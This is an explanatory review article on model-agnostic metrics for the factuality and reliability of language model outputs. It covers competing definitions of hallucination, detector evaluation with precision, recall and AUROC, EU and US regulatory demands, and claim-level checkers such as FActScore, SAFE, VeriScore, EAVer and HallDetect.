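# Model-agnostic metrics for the factuality and reliability of language model outputs

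## What factuality, reliability and model-agnostic mean

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities fitted to a very large body of writing. This procedure does not check the text against the world, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Researchers, companies and public bodies have therefore built metrics that measure how often a model's statements are true and how dependably it produces true ones. A model-agnostic metric works on any model, including future models and those whose makers disclose nothing about them. The terms "factuality", "reliability" and "model-agnostic" each have more than one meaning in the literature, and scores based on different meanings are not comparable.

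### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality means that a statement agrees with the facts, as established by outside evidence. Faithfulness means that a statement agrees with the text the model received, whether or not that text is true. The text may be an article to summarize or, in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), passages that a search component fetches and gives to the model with the user's question.

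In an example adapted from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the model's source document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. The answer "2001" is faithful to the document but false, because Google was founded in 1998. The answer "1998" is true but contradicts the document. If an answer adds that Larry Page and Sergey Brin started the company, that claim is also true, but the document neither supports nor contradicts it because it never mentions them.

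Whether false claims or unsupported ones matter more depends on the task. A summary that corrects a contract's errors without saying so is a bad summary. For question answering, *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) argues that catching false claims is more important than catching unsupported ones, and that a true statement from outside the retrieved passages is not an error.

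In practice, "the facts" means a reference that the evaluator trusts. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a metric named Factual Correctness and defines it as the alignment of a response with an authoritative reference. If the reference is out of date, the metric measures faithfulness to a bad source rather than factuality.

### Hallucination

In its broadest sense, "hallucination" means any fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage the source document did not support, even a true one. As models grew more capable, it came to mean false content in general. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses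 the word for both factuality errors and faithfulness errors.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, distinguish factuality from hallucination. Factuality, in their view, needs an oracle outside the model. They define hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, either the input (intrinsic hallucination) or the training data (extrinsic hallucination). A model whose training data end in September 2023 will give Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris Games, but under their definition it is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) goes further and counts even a correct statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it. Fadeeva and colleagues take nearly the opposite position.

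| Answer | Support in the source only | Bang and colleagues | Fadeeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2001", from a document that gives 2001 (false) | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| "1998", against a document that gives 2001 (true) | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "Tokyo", from a model trained up to 2023, no document (false) | Does not apply | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
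| A description of a bookshop that does not exist, no document (false) | Does not apply | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The definitions of hallucination in Bang et al. and Fadeeva et al. agree on only one of the four rows, so a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is close to meaningless unless the person making it says which definition they used.

Liu and colleagues propose a form that any definition of hallucination should take. The evaluator specifies a reference world (what counts as true), the part of that world the model could access, and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim, meaning each single checkable statement extracted from the answer, is then judged true, false or unknown. An answer counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. This form is useful mainly because it makes the evaluator's assumptions explicit,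 but the "at least one" rule means that most of a model's long answers can count as hallucinations even when nearly all its claims are true. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with 50 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one false claim.

Definitions also differ on whether abstaining, for example by answering "I don't know", counts as hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, labels cautious answers as free of hallucination. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining prevents hallucination without adding any knowledge, so a model that declined every question would never hallucinate but would be useless. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, sets out a much stricter definition from computability theory, under which a model hallucinates whenever its output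 differs from the one correct output. Read literally, this definition makes "I don't know" a hallucination too. The well-known theorem that every computable language model must hallucinate relies on this definition, so it is less informative than it seems for a buyer assessing a system that can decline to answer.

### Reliability

Reliability is how dependably a system gives correct answers across repeats, rewordings, days and conditions. If the model is given a document with the right year in it, it might answer "1998" on Monday, which is both factual and faithful, and "2001" on Tuesday, with the same document and the same question. Inspecting Monday's answer would not have revealed Tuesday's, so reliability is a property of the system over many answers rather than of any single answer.

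The term "reliability" comes from engineering. NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international standard's definition: the ability of an item "to perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) explain that this requires a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. The evidence is no longer valid once the model, its document collection or its tools change. They count abstaining as reliable behaviour when the system has incomplete support for an answer. They also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, a strict standard that an evaluator can apply only where the reasoning is visible.

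Models with the same average accuracy can differ in reliability. Suppose two models each average 80% on 100 questions. The first always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong, while the second has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. If the test is run five times, the first model answers 80 questions correctly in all five runs, and the second only about 33. Users can learn which kinds of questions to avoid with the first model but not with the second, because it is equally likely to fail on any question.

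Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, build on this point for agents, which are models that act through software tools. They split reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety in the sense of bounded harm. They keep all four independent of capability, so an agent that fails a task on every attempt gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Scores of this kind therefore need to be reported alongside accuracy.

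### Three objects that share the name "metric"

A detector scores how likely a single answer or claim is to be false. A help desk could use one to hold back risky replies. A benchmark scores a whole model on a fixed test. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to compute a benchmark score, which is to split each response into claims, check each claim against retrieved evidence, calculate the percentage of true claims in each response, and average those percentages over the test. Evaluators can also score the metric itself by comparing its verdicts with those of human fact-checkers.

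All of these are usually reported as decimals between 0 and 1. A "factuality score of 0.63" on a vendor's page might mean that a particular answer is 63% likely to be true, that 63% of the model's claims are true, or that the vendor's checking tool has an agreement score of 0.63 with human judgment. These measures also depend on one another, since a checker's errors carry over into any benchmark built on its automatic claim checks.

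### Precision, recall and AUROC

The usual ways to evaluate a scoring method require answers that people have already judged true or false. In the invented example below, a detector has scored ten answers, and fact-checkers have found four of them false.

| Answer | Detector's risk score | Fact-checkers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | False |
| B | 0.85 | False |
| C | 0.74 | Correct |
| D | 0.66 | False |
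| E | 0.51 | Correct |
| F | 0.43 | Correct |
| G | 0.35 | False |
| H | 0.22 | Correct |
| I | 0.15 | Correct |
| J | 0.08 | Correct |

If the operator flags every answer that scores above 0.5, the flagged answers are A to E, and three of them are false. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, here 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags, here 3/4 or 0.75, because it misses G. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases precision to 1 and cuts recall to 0.5. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.67 at the threshold of 0.5. For comparison, Wang and colleagues report that the best verifier in a 2023 test, GPT-4 with Google search, reached an F1 of 0.63 at identifying false claims against human labels.

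AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Pairing each of the table's four false answers with each of its six correct ones gives 24 pairs. A and B score higher than all six correct answers, D higher than five and G higher than three, so the detector ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Rabanser and colleagues do the same calculation with confidence instead of risk, counting the pairs in which a success had higher confidence than a failure.

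AUROC does not reflect how common false answers are, which matters in purchasing. Suppose correct answers were ten times as common, with the same spread of scores, giving 60 correct and 4 false. AUROC would stay at 0.83 and recall at 0.75. But the flagged answers would now include 3 false and 20 correct ones, so precision would fall to 0.13, and staff reviewing them would spend most of their time on correct answers.

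Real data show the same effect. Fadeeva and colleagues report AUROC alongside PR-AUC, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. On long answers from a small Llama model, one version of their detector reached an AUROC of 0.641 but a PR-AUC of only 0.140. A baseline that did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.497) had a PR-AUC of 0.058. Guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of false claims, so about 6% of the claims were false. The detector's PR-AUC was more than twice the guessing level, but still far too low for it to run unattended.

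### What the evaluator can see

Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors and sorts them into three levels of access.

With output-only (black-box) access, the evaluator sees only the text that the model returns, as does anyone who uses a closed model through an ordinary chat window. The evaluator can still ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

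With probability access (grey-box), an evaluator can also see the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. A simple detector at this level treats an answer made of improbable tokens as risky. When the retrieved passages do not support a claim, Fadeeva and colleagues compute how probable its words would have been if the model had not received the passages. This method demands more than the simple detector, because the model's interface must be able to score text that the evaluator chooses.

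White-box (internal) access includes the model's weights, its hidden states (the numbers each layer computes as it processes text) and its attention maps (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones). White-box detectors often use a small classifier trained on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones.

### Three senses of "model-agnostic"

"Model-agnostic" most often means only that a method doesn't need access to the model's internals. A developer can therefore truthfully describe any method that uses only outputs as working with any model.

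In a stricter sense, a model-agnostic method assumes nothing about how the model was built or trained. HalluLens tests only outputs, yet it falls short of this standard. It defines extrinsic hallucinations as departures from the training data, which outsiders rarely know. Bang and colleagues therefore draw questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this as a documented approximation that is imperfect for long answers. A third HalluLens task mostly avoids this problem by asking about things that do not exist, which no training set can have covered.

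In its strongest sense, "model-agnostic" means that scores are comparable between models. This property is called measurement invariance, and it holds when two models with the same true error rate receive the same score on average. A metric can lack it even if it needs no access to a model's internals. Suppose a detector uses only a model's outputs, sampling five answers to each question and scoring risk by how much they differ. Two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. The first gives a different wrong answer each time, so the detector marks those 20 questions as risky. The second repeats the same wrong answer all five times, so the detector gives its 20 a risk score of zero. The detector therefore reports a large difference in risk between two models with the same error rate.

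Detectors behave differently from model to model. Li and colleagues ran one that compares repeated answers on question-answering tasks, and its AUROC was 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.60 for Qwen3-14B. This gap shows that a detector that runs on every model may not work equally well on all of them. It does not by itself prove that the same score carries a different risk on each model, because the two models also made different mistakes on the same questions.

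An adaptable metric carries over to new tasks, subject areas and languages, whereas a model-agnostic one carries over to new models. Few methods have much evidence of adaptability because, as Li and colleagues note, most studies test detectors on a narrow set of tasks, typically factual questions or mathematics. Their own comparison spans 17 datasets, including summaries, program code, tool use and a multilingual reading test. To cover that range, they had to judge whole responses, because smaller units such as claims are hard to define consistently across such different outputs. A computer program, for example, doesn't break up naturally into claims the way a biography does. Answer length can also rule out a method. Of the 13 general-purpose detectors that Fadeeva and colleagues tried on short answers, only 5 were usable on long ones.

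## Who wants one measure for every model, and why

A metric that must work on every model is harder to build than one fitted to a single model, and it can usually draw on less information. The people who want such metrics are mostly outside the companies that build the models. Regulators write rules for systems that do not exist yet, buyers must choose between vendors, and fact-checkers see only the text a chatbot returns.

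### European law: declare your accuracy, choose your metric

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems only. It normally applies to a model used in a tool that screens job applicants, but not to the same model used in a chatbot for general questions. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must also declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

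The article specifies no metric or minimum score. It could hardly do so, since it applies equally to a language model, a tumour classifier and a credit-scoring formula. The Commission must instead encourage "the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", working with benchmarking authorities and with metrology bodies (the institutes that maintain measurement standards). Until those methods exist, each provider chooses its own. Suppose one vendor of a screening tool declares that applicants' documents support 94% of the claims in its summaries, and a rival declares that its tool answers 88% of test questions correctly. Both might satisfy the duty to declare, but an employer cannot use the figures to tell which tool makes fewer mistakes, because the first measures faithfulness and the second measures factuality.

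Lawyers and machine-learning researchers also use different terms, which makes it harder to turn the article into a test. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to narrow that gap for robustness, partly to inform the benchmarks the Commission is supposed to encourage.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and other guidance were late and member states were slow to set up the national authorities. The standards cover much more than accuracy, so the lack of an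 agreed accuracy metric can explain only part of the delay.

### American procurement: "truth-seeking" models

Federal agencies in the United States already have to ask vendors about truthfulness. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the White House budget office, requires agencies to write two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into new contracts for language models, except for national security systems. Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accurate history, science and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty when good sources are missing or disagree.

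That last requirement makes measurement harder. A model that guesses when uncertain can give as many correct answers as one that expresses uncertainty, so accuracy alone does not show which one meets the requirement.

The evidence that agencies must request is mostly the vendor's own paperwork:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is the developer's summary of matters such as training, known risks and test results
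- guides for users
- a channel through which users can report outputs that break the principles

Vought notes that the cards often include benchmark scores but does not require the scores. An agency can therefore complete the minimum check without seeing any score for truthfulness.

An agency that wants more may ask what the developer did in training that affects factuality. It may also ask for benchmark scores on honesty or on accuracy with ambiguous versus straightforward questions, and for features that make the model cite its sources. This optional list also includes evaluation tools that compare outputs across models, which are the nearest thing to a common measure. But the vendor still picks and runs the benchmarks, and Vought doesn't set a standard metric or a passing score.

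Without an agreed error rate, the requirements are hard to enforce. Agencies should write them into contracts with a right to terminate if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, but the evidence of a violation is likely to be a handful of bad outputs that users have reported. Every language model produces some false statements, so a handful of examples cannot distinguish a poor model from a good one with many users.

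Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) restated the requirement in an acquisition letter. The memo expires two years after it was issued unless the budget office extends it.

### Evaluators who see only the outputs

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading chatbots the same questions every day and publishes the results. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), it says its main reason for doing this independently is that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework". Someone has to compare the companies' promises with what their tools do.

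On its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact also argues from the number of people who use AI. Google reports that 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews, the model-written summaries in its search results. Full Fact considers the accuracy of such tools as much a matter of public interest as the accuracy of broadcasters or government statistics, and wants trust in them to rest "on evidence rather than marketing claims". It intends the results for both ordinary users and the institutions that hold technology companies to account.

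The charity also reports that the chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC there is broad agreement that companies should give independent auditors access to their systems. That access would help an auditor examine one company, but it would not by itself allow a comparison with a rival that grants none. If even one product in a comparison returns only text, a method that ranks them all must work from text.

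Testing outputs also measures the whole product that people use, which includes more than the model. Vought lists system prompts (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), classifiers, filters and further training among the changes that a reseller may make to a developer's model. Any of these can make answers more or less accurate. Federal agencies often buy through resellers, and how much they learn about the underlying model depends on whether the developer cooperates. An agency that has only a login can still ask the product 500 questions and check the answers.

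### Models change faster than methods

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many test results, for about a year. No model since then has led for as long, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. At one change every seven weeks, the lead would change about 15 times during the two-year life of the American procurement memo.

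The short time that models stay at the top is a serious problem for any method fitted to one model. A classifier trained on a model's hidden states learns patterns in that model's internal numbers, which differ in a new model. The evaluator then has to collect new answers, have people label them true or false, and train the classifier again. If that takes four weeks, more than half of a model's typical time at the top has passed before the classifier is ready.

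The argument has limits, because many organisations go on using a model after it loses the lead. The index also tracks general capability, so a new leader does not necessarily make fewer factual errors. Turnover matters most to people who publish comparisons of the best current models. A hospital that installs one open-weight model and keeps it for two years has time to fit a detector to it, and may be right to do so.

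Methods can also become outdated because of the model that judges the answers. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human misconceptions, could take answers from any model but relied on one judge model to mark them automatically. Bang and colleagues report that researchers now rarely use this judge because the OpenAI model underneath it is no longer available.

### Researchers want methods that work across tasks

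Researchers complain that detectors built for one kind of task fail on others. In *VERITAS*, Ramamurthy, Rajeev and colleagues (2024) wrote that no single detection model worked across task formats and subject areas. They trained several of their own on a mixture of claim checking, summaries, question answering and dialogue. All of the VERITAS models check an answer against documents supplied with it, so they measure faithfulness, although the paper's subtitle refers to "reliability evaluation".

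The table gives the percentage of verdicts each detector got right. The figures for questions are simple averages over three test sets, and those for dialogue are simple averages over two.

| Detector | Claims | Questions | Dialogue | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 76.1 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| VERITAS 8B | 74.0 | 79.0 | 74.1 | 76.5 |
| Lynx 8B | 69.3 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
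| Bespoke MiniCheck 7B | 77.4 | 73.5 | 60.0 | 69.6 |
| MiniCheck DeBERTa | 73.1 | 57.8 | 51.3 | 58.2 |

The results for the two MiniCheck models support the complaint. The larger one scored highest of all the models on claims but was mediocre on dialogue. The smaller one, which its developers had trained only to verify claims, scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing on dialogue. A buyer who saw only the claims results would have thought it nearly as good as GPT-4 Turbo.

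Lynx fits the argument of Ramamurthy and colleagues less well. It was trained on question answering, yet its overall average is only 0.6 points below that of VERITAS 8B. It was weaker on claims and dialogue and stronger on questions, though part of its training data came from the same source as one of the question sets. GPT-4 Turbo, which had no special training for the task, had the highest average. So a detector that worked tolerably well across all three formats already existed, and the case for VERITAS rests largely on cost and speed. VERITAS did beat GPT-4 Turbo by 11 points on data from two businesses, but those sets had only 200 examples in total.

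In a newer study covering many more models, *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six sets of hallucination metrics on the outputs of 37 language models from five families, using four datasets and five decoding methods (ways of picking each next token). The metrics often disagreed with human judgment. Scores also did not improve consistently with model size, which could mean either that the larger models were no more truthful or that the metrics did not detect the improvement. Using a language model as the judge, particularly GPT-4, gave the best overall results. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the field needs more robust metrics. Their evidence is more relevant to a buyer than the VERITAS comparison, because a buyer needs to know whether a metric remains reliable when the model changes as well as when the task does.

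### The case against a common measure

A model's developers have the most information about it. They can read its hidden states and token probabilities, and they know what was in its training data. Vought partly concedes this when he tells agencies that more information is generally available from sources closer to the original developer. A measure that has to work on every model doesn't use most of this information, so it may miss errors that the developer could have caught.

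But a buyer can rarely check a vendor's internal measurement or compare it with a rival's. This is especially hard for American agencies, because Vought advises them to avoid, where practicable, requirements that would force vendors to disclose model weights. Vendors can still use what they know under a common measure. A vendor with a good internal detector can attach a risk score to every answer. An outside evaluator then fact-checks a sample of the answers and calculates how well the scores separate the false ones from the correct ones, using AUROC for instance, without seeing inside the model. The vendor gets credit for its better information, and the buyer gets an independently verified result. This arrangement doesn't help with a vendor that keeps its risk scores to itself. How much that matters depends on how many more errors can be caught using internal signals than using outputs alone.

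Once a common benchmark matters for sales, developers also have a reason to tune their models to it, and published questions can end up in training data even if nobody intends it. If a model that normally answers 70% of questions correctly has memorised the answers to 40 of a benchmark's 200 questions, it will get those 40 right plus about 112 of the other 160, for a score of 76%.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by replacing the questions while keeping the definitions and marking rules fixed, but this makes the evaluation less transparent. Full Fact prints its questions and model answers in an appendix, which lets anyone check its work but also lets developers train on that material. Evaluators can get some of both benefits by keeping questions secret until after they are used, though outsiders can't check the scores until the questions are published. New questions may also be harder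 or easier than the old ones, so evaluators have to reuse some questions from one round to the next to keep scores comparable over time.

Testing on unseen questions does not help if a model can score well without being accurate. A developer could earn a perfect consistency score on such questions by training a model to repeat its answers, right or wrong. A common measure that will influence purchases therefore has to include some check against the facts.

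Vendors could also game their scores without a common measure, because a vendor that chooses its own test can pick the one with the best result without training for it. If a model with a true accuracy of 80% takes ten different tests of 100 questions each, all equally hard, its best score will average about 86% by chance alone, and the vendor can print that score on the model card.

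## Checking each claim against outside evidence

Whether a statement is true depends on the world, not on who or what wrote it. If a chatbot gives 2023 as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen and Wikipedia gives 2020, an evaluator can find the mistake without knowing anything about the chatbot. On this view, a measure of factuality needs only the text and good evidence, so the same procedure can score writing by any model or person. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) ranked 12 language models by the accuracy of their biographies and scored human-written biographies in the same way. Methods that read a model's hidden states or compare its repeated answers could not score the human biographies, because they need more than a finished text.

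Here too, the evaluator judges truth against a source that users trust, so the score is only as reliable as that evidence. The score also depends on how the evaluator turns an answer into claims.

### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Most current methods follow a procedure established by FActScore and by SAFE, a search-based evaluator that Wei and colleagues published in 2024.

The checker first splits the answer into claims, because a single sentence often contains several. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that a prime minister announced a $50 billion stimulus while unemployment fell to 3.8%. Either claim could be true without the other. In biographies written by ChatGPT, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict for each sentence would have hidden which parts were supported.

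Each claim then has to make sense by itself. From a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore extracts "His notable film credits include The Game", which is a poor search query because "his" could refer to anyone. SAFE adds a step in which a model replaces vague references with names. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) avoids this step by showing the splitter up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after it.

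Some claims cannot be checked at all. One answer in Song and colleagues' study compared betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape, and SAFE extracted the comparison as a claim. VeriScore keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It extracted 2.31 such claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and only 0.03 from short stories. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. This result is less impressive because the raters were told to favour lists with little uncheckable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

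FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia as evidence, while SAFE and VeriScore search Google. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A language model then compares the claim with the evidence. VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none. It counts all other claims as unsupported, including those that the search results neither support nor contradict.

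### Precision, recall and the choice of K

The last step turns the verdicts into a score. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its precision is S/T. A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answered. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people and had human fact-checkers check the claims. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

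Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built automatic checkers, for which they reported an error of less than 2 percentage points. But that figure depends on choosing the best checker for each model, because a checker's accuracy varies with the model that wrote the text. One checker came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and within 0.4 for ChatGPT, but its score for PerplexityAI was 9.9 points too low. No single checker stayed within 2 points for all three models, although the two that Min and colleagues recommend ranked the models correctly.

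A model can also score high on precision by saying little. A biography of Mary I of England can be accurate throughout without explaining how she came to the throne. Refusals don't count against a model either, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the score.

SAFE's answer to this problem is F1@K, which combines precision with a form of recall. K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain:

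- P = S / T
- R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

The table compares a long answer with 20 supported and 5 unsupported claims and a short one with 4 supported claims and no errors.

| Answer | Precision | F1@4 | F1@20 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long: 20 supported, 5 unsupported | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Short: 4 supported, 0 unsupported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

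The short answer scores higher than the long one at K = 4, the same at K = 5, and much lower at K = 20 or 64. Choosing K therefore means deciding how much information a user wants, which differs between a patient asking for a dose and a student asking for an essay.

A high K can also reward guessing. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the long answer with K at 64, that threshold is about 22%. If the model adds ten guesses and three are supported, precision falls from 0.80 to 0.66, but F1@64 rises from 0.45 to 0.46.

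Evaluators disagree on how to set K. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they test, which ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot requests to 32 for prompts designed to elicit long factual answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. With either method, adding a model that makes many claims can raise K and lower every other model's score, even though their answers are the same. Fixing K in advance prevents this, but the number is still arbitrary. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) instead measures recall against a fixed list of reference facts for each question. This is a better definition of completeness, but somebody has to write the lists, and a correct claim that isn't on the list counts as unsupported.

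### Newer checkers use fewer searches

Researchers still use FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, but mostly as baselines for more efficient methods. SAFE is inefficient because it searches for each claim separately, even when ten claims concern the same person. *VeriFastScore* (2025) uses a specially trained model to extract and verify an answer's claims together. FIRE, another 2025 method, searches repeatedly until it can judge a claim.

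*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to manage the whole process. EAVer groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about the whole group, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the group and summarizes the results in a reusable note. The models learned this from 1,447 worked examples written by Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the correct verdicts.

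The table gives the checkers' results on FaStFact-Bench, where people extracted and labelled the claims. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The last column is the share of unsupported claims that the checker wrongly marked as supported. The search counts are averages over this test and a second one.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 (%) | Unsupported claims passed (%) |
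|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9 |

EAVer did best and used far fewer searches, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 than all five older search-based checkers without looking anything up, which counts against the view that outside evidence is what matters. The comparison is rough, however, because each checker extracted its own claims and Zheng and colleagues scored only those worded closely enough to the human list, so the checkers were not all scored on the same claims. On the second test set, VeriFastScore beat Claude Opus 4.8 by more than five points.

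When a checker skips some searches and judges those claims from memory, the score no longer measures only agreement with outside evidence. A checker trained on much the same web pages as the model it evaluates may also share that model's misconceptions. One safeguard is to skip the search only when the checker is very confident. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a checking step with a confidence threshold of 0.995.

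### HallDetect: entailment against a supplied document

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) introduces HallDetect, which replaces the judge model with a small entailment classifier. The classifier estimates whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. HallDetect is designed to run on a single consumer graphics card. It checks an answer against a document supplied by the user, so it measures faithfulness to that document rather than factuality.

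HallDetect first uses a language model to extract the claims from an answer. It then cuts the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages of different lengths, and a classifier compares each claim with every passage. A claim's score is its highest probability of support from any passage minus its highest probability of contradiction from any passage. The risk score for the whole answer is 1 minus the geometric mean of the claim scores, or 1 if any claim scores zero or less. HallDetect flags answers at a risk threshold of 0.5.

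This rule penalizes contradictions heavily but treats invented details inconsistently. Suppose nine claims score 0.9 and the tenth is a made-up detail absent from the document. If the tenth claim's highest probabilities are 0.06 for support and 0.01 for contradiction, it scores 0.05, the answer's risk is 0.33, and the answer passes. If the probability of contradiction is 0.07 instead, the claim scores below zero and the risk rises to 1. The rule is also more likely to flag long answers wrongly. If the classifier finds a contradiction in 3% of correct claims and its errors are independent, an entirely faithful answer with 20 claims has a 46% chance of being flagged.

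On human-labelled news summaries, HallDetect's F1 was between 0.73 and 0.77, depending on which language model extracted the claims. It caught at least 96% of the unfaithful summaries, with precision between 0.58 and 0.64. The same classifier, applied to each summary as a whole, had a precision of 0.83 but caught only 52%. Oukelmoun and colleagues note that this comparison cannot separate the benefit of splitting the summary from that of splitting the document.

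Results elsewhere were less consistent. On dialogue summaries, the best F1 was 0.36, and nearly four out of five flags were false alarms. On biomedical questions, F1 ranged from 0.46 to 0.67 depending on which model did the extraction, while a simple measure of similarity between source and answer scored 0.60. All figures come from single runs, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, which they consider its closest rival. HallDetect looks useful for finding passages that a person should review, but its precision is too low to reject answers without human review.

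### How the splitting changes the score

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) ran several checkers on the same set of answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE extracted about 94 claims per answer, VeriScore 34 and a newer method called FastFact 17. Each checker uses its claim count as the denominator of its precision score.

The extra claims are often near-duplicates. From one sentence about Longwood House, SAFE extracted the claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Suppose an answer contains only that sentence, which is fully supported, and a false sentence that yields one claim. The answer's precision is 0.80 if the checker splits the first sentence into four claims and 0.50 if it leaves the sentence whole.

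Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also lose the part that most needs checking. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A source might confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory contributed to the reputation.

One proposed fix is to test the split before using it. *DecMetrics* (2025) includes a completeness score, the probability that the extracted claims together support the original text. A low score would show that the split lost information. Asking a model to repair its own splits is less dependable because, as *CREDENCE* notes, the model can create new compound claims while fixing old ones. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead tests rechecking each piece with the full claim as context. It also found that splitting a claim into as many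 facts as it contains avoided the worst losses from forcing every claim into six fixed slots.

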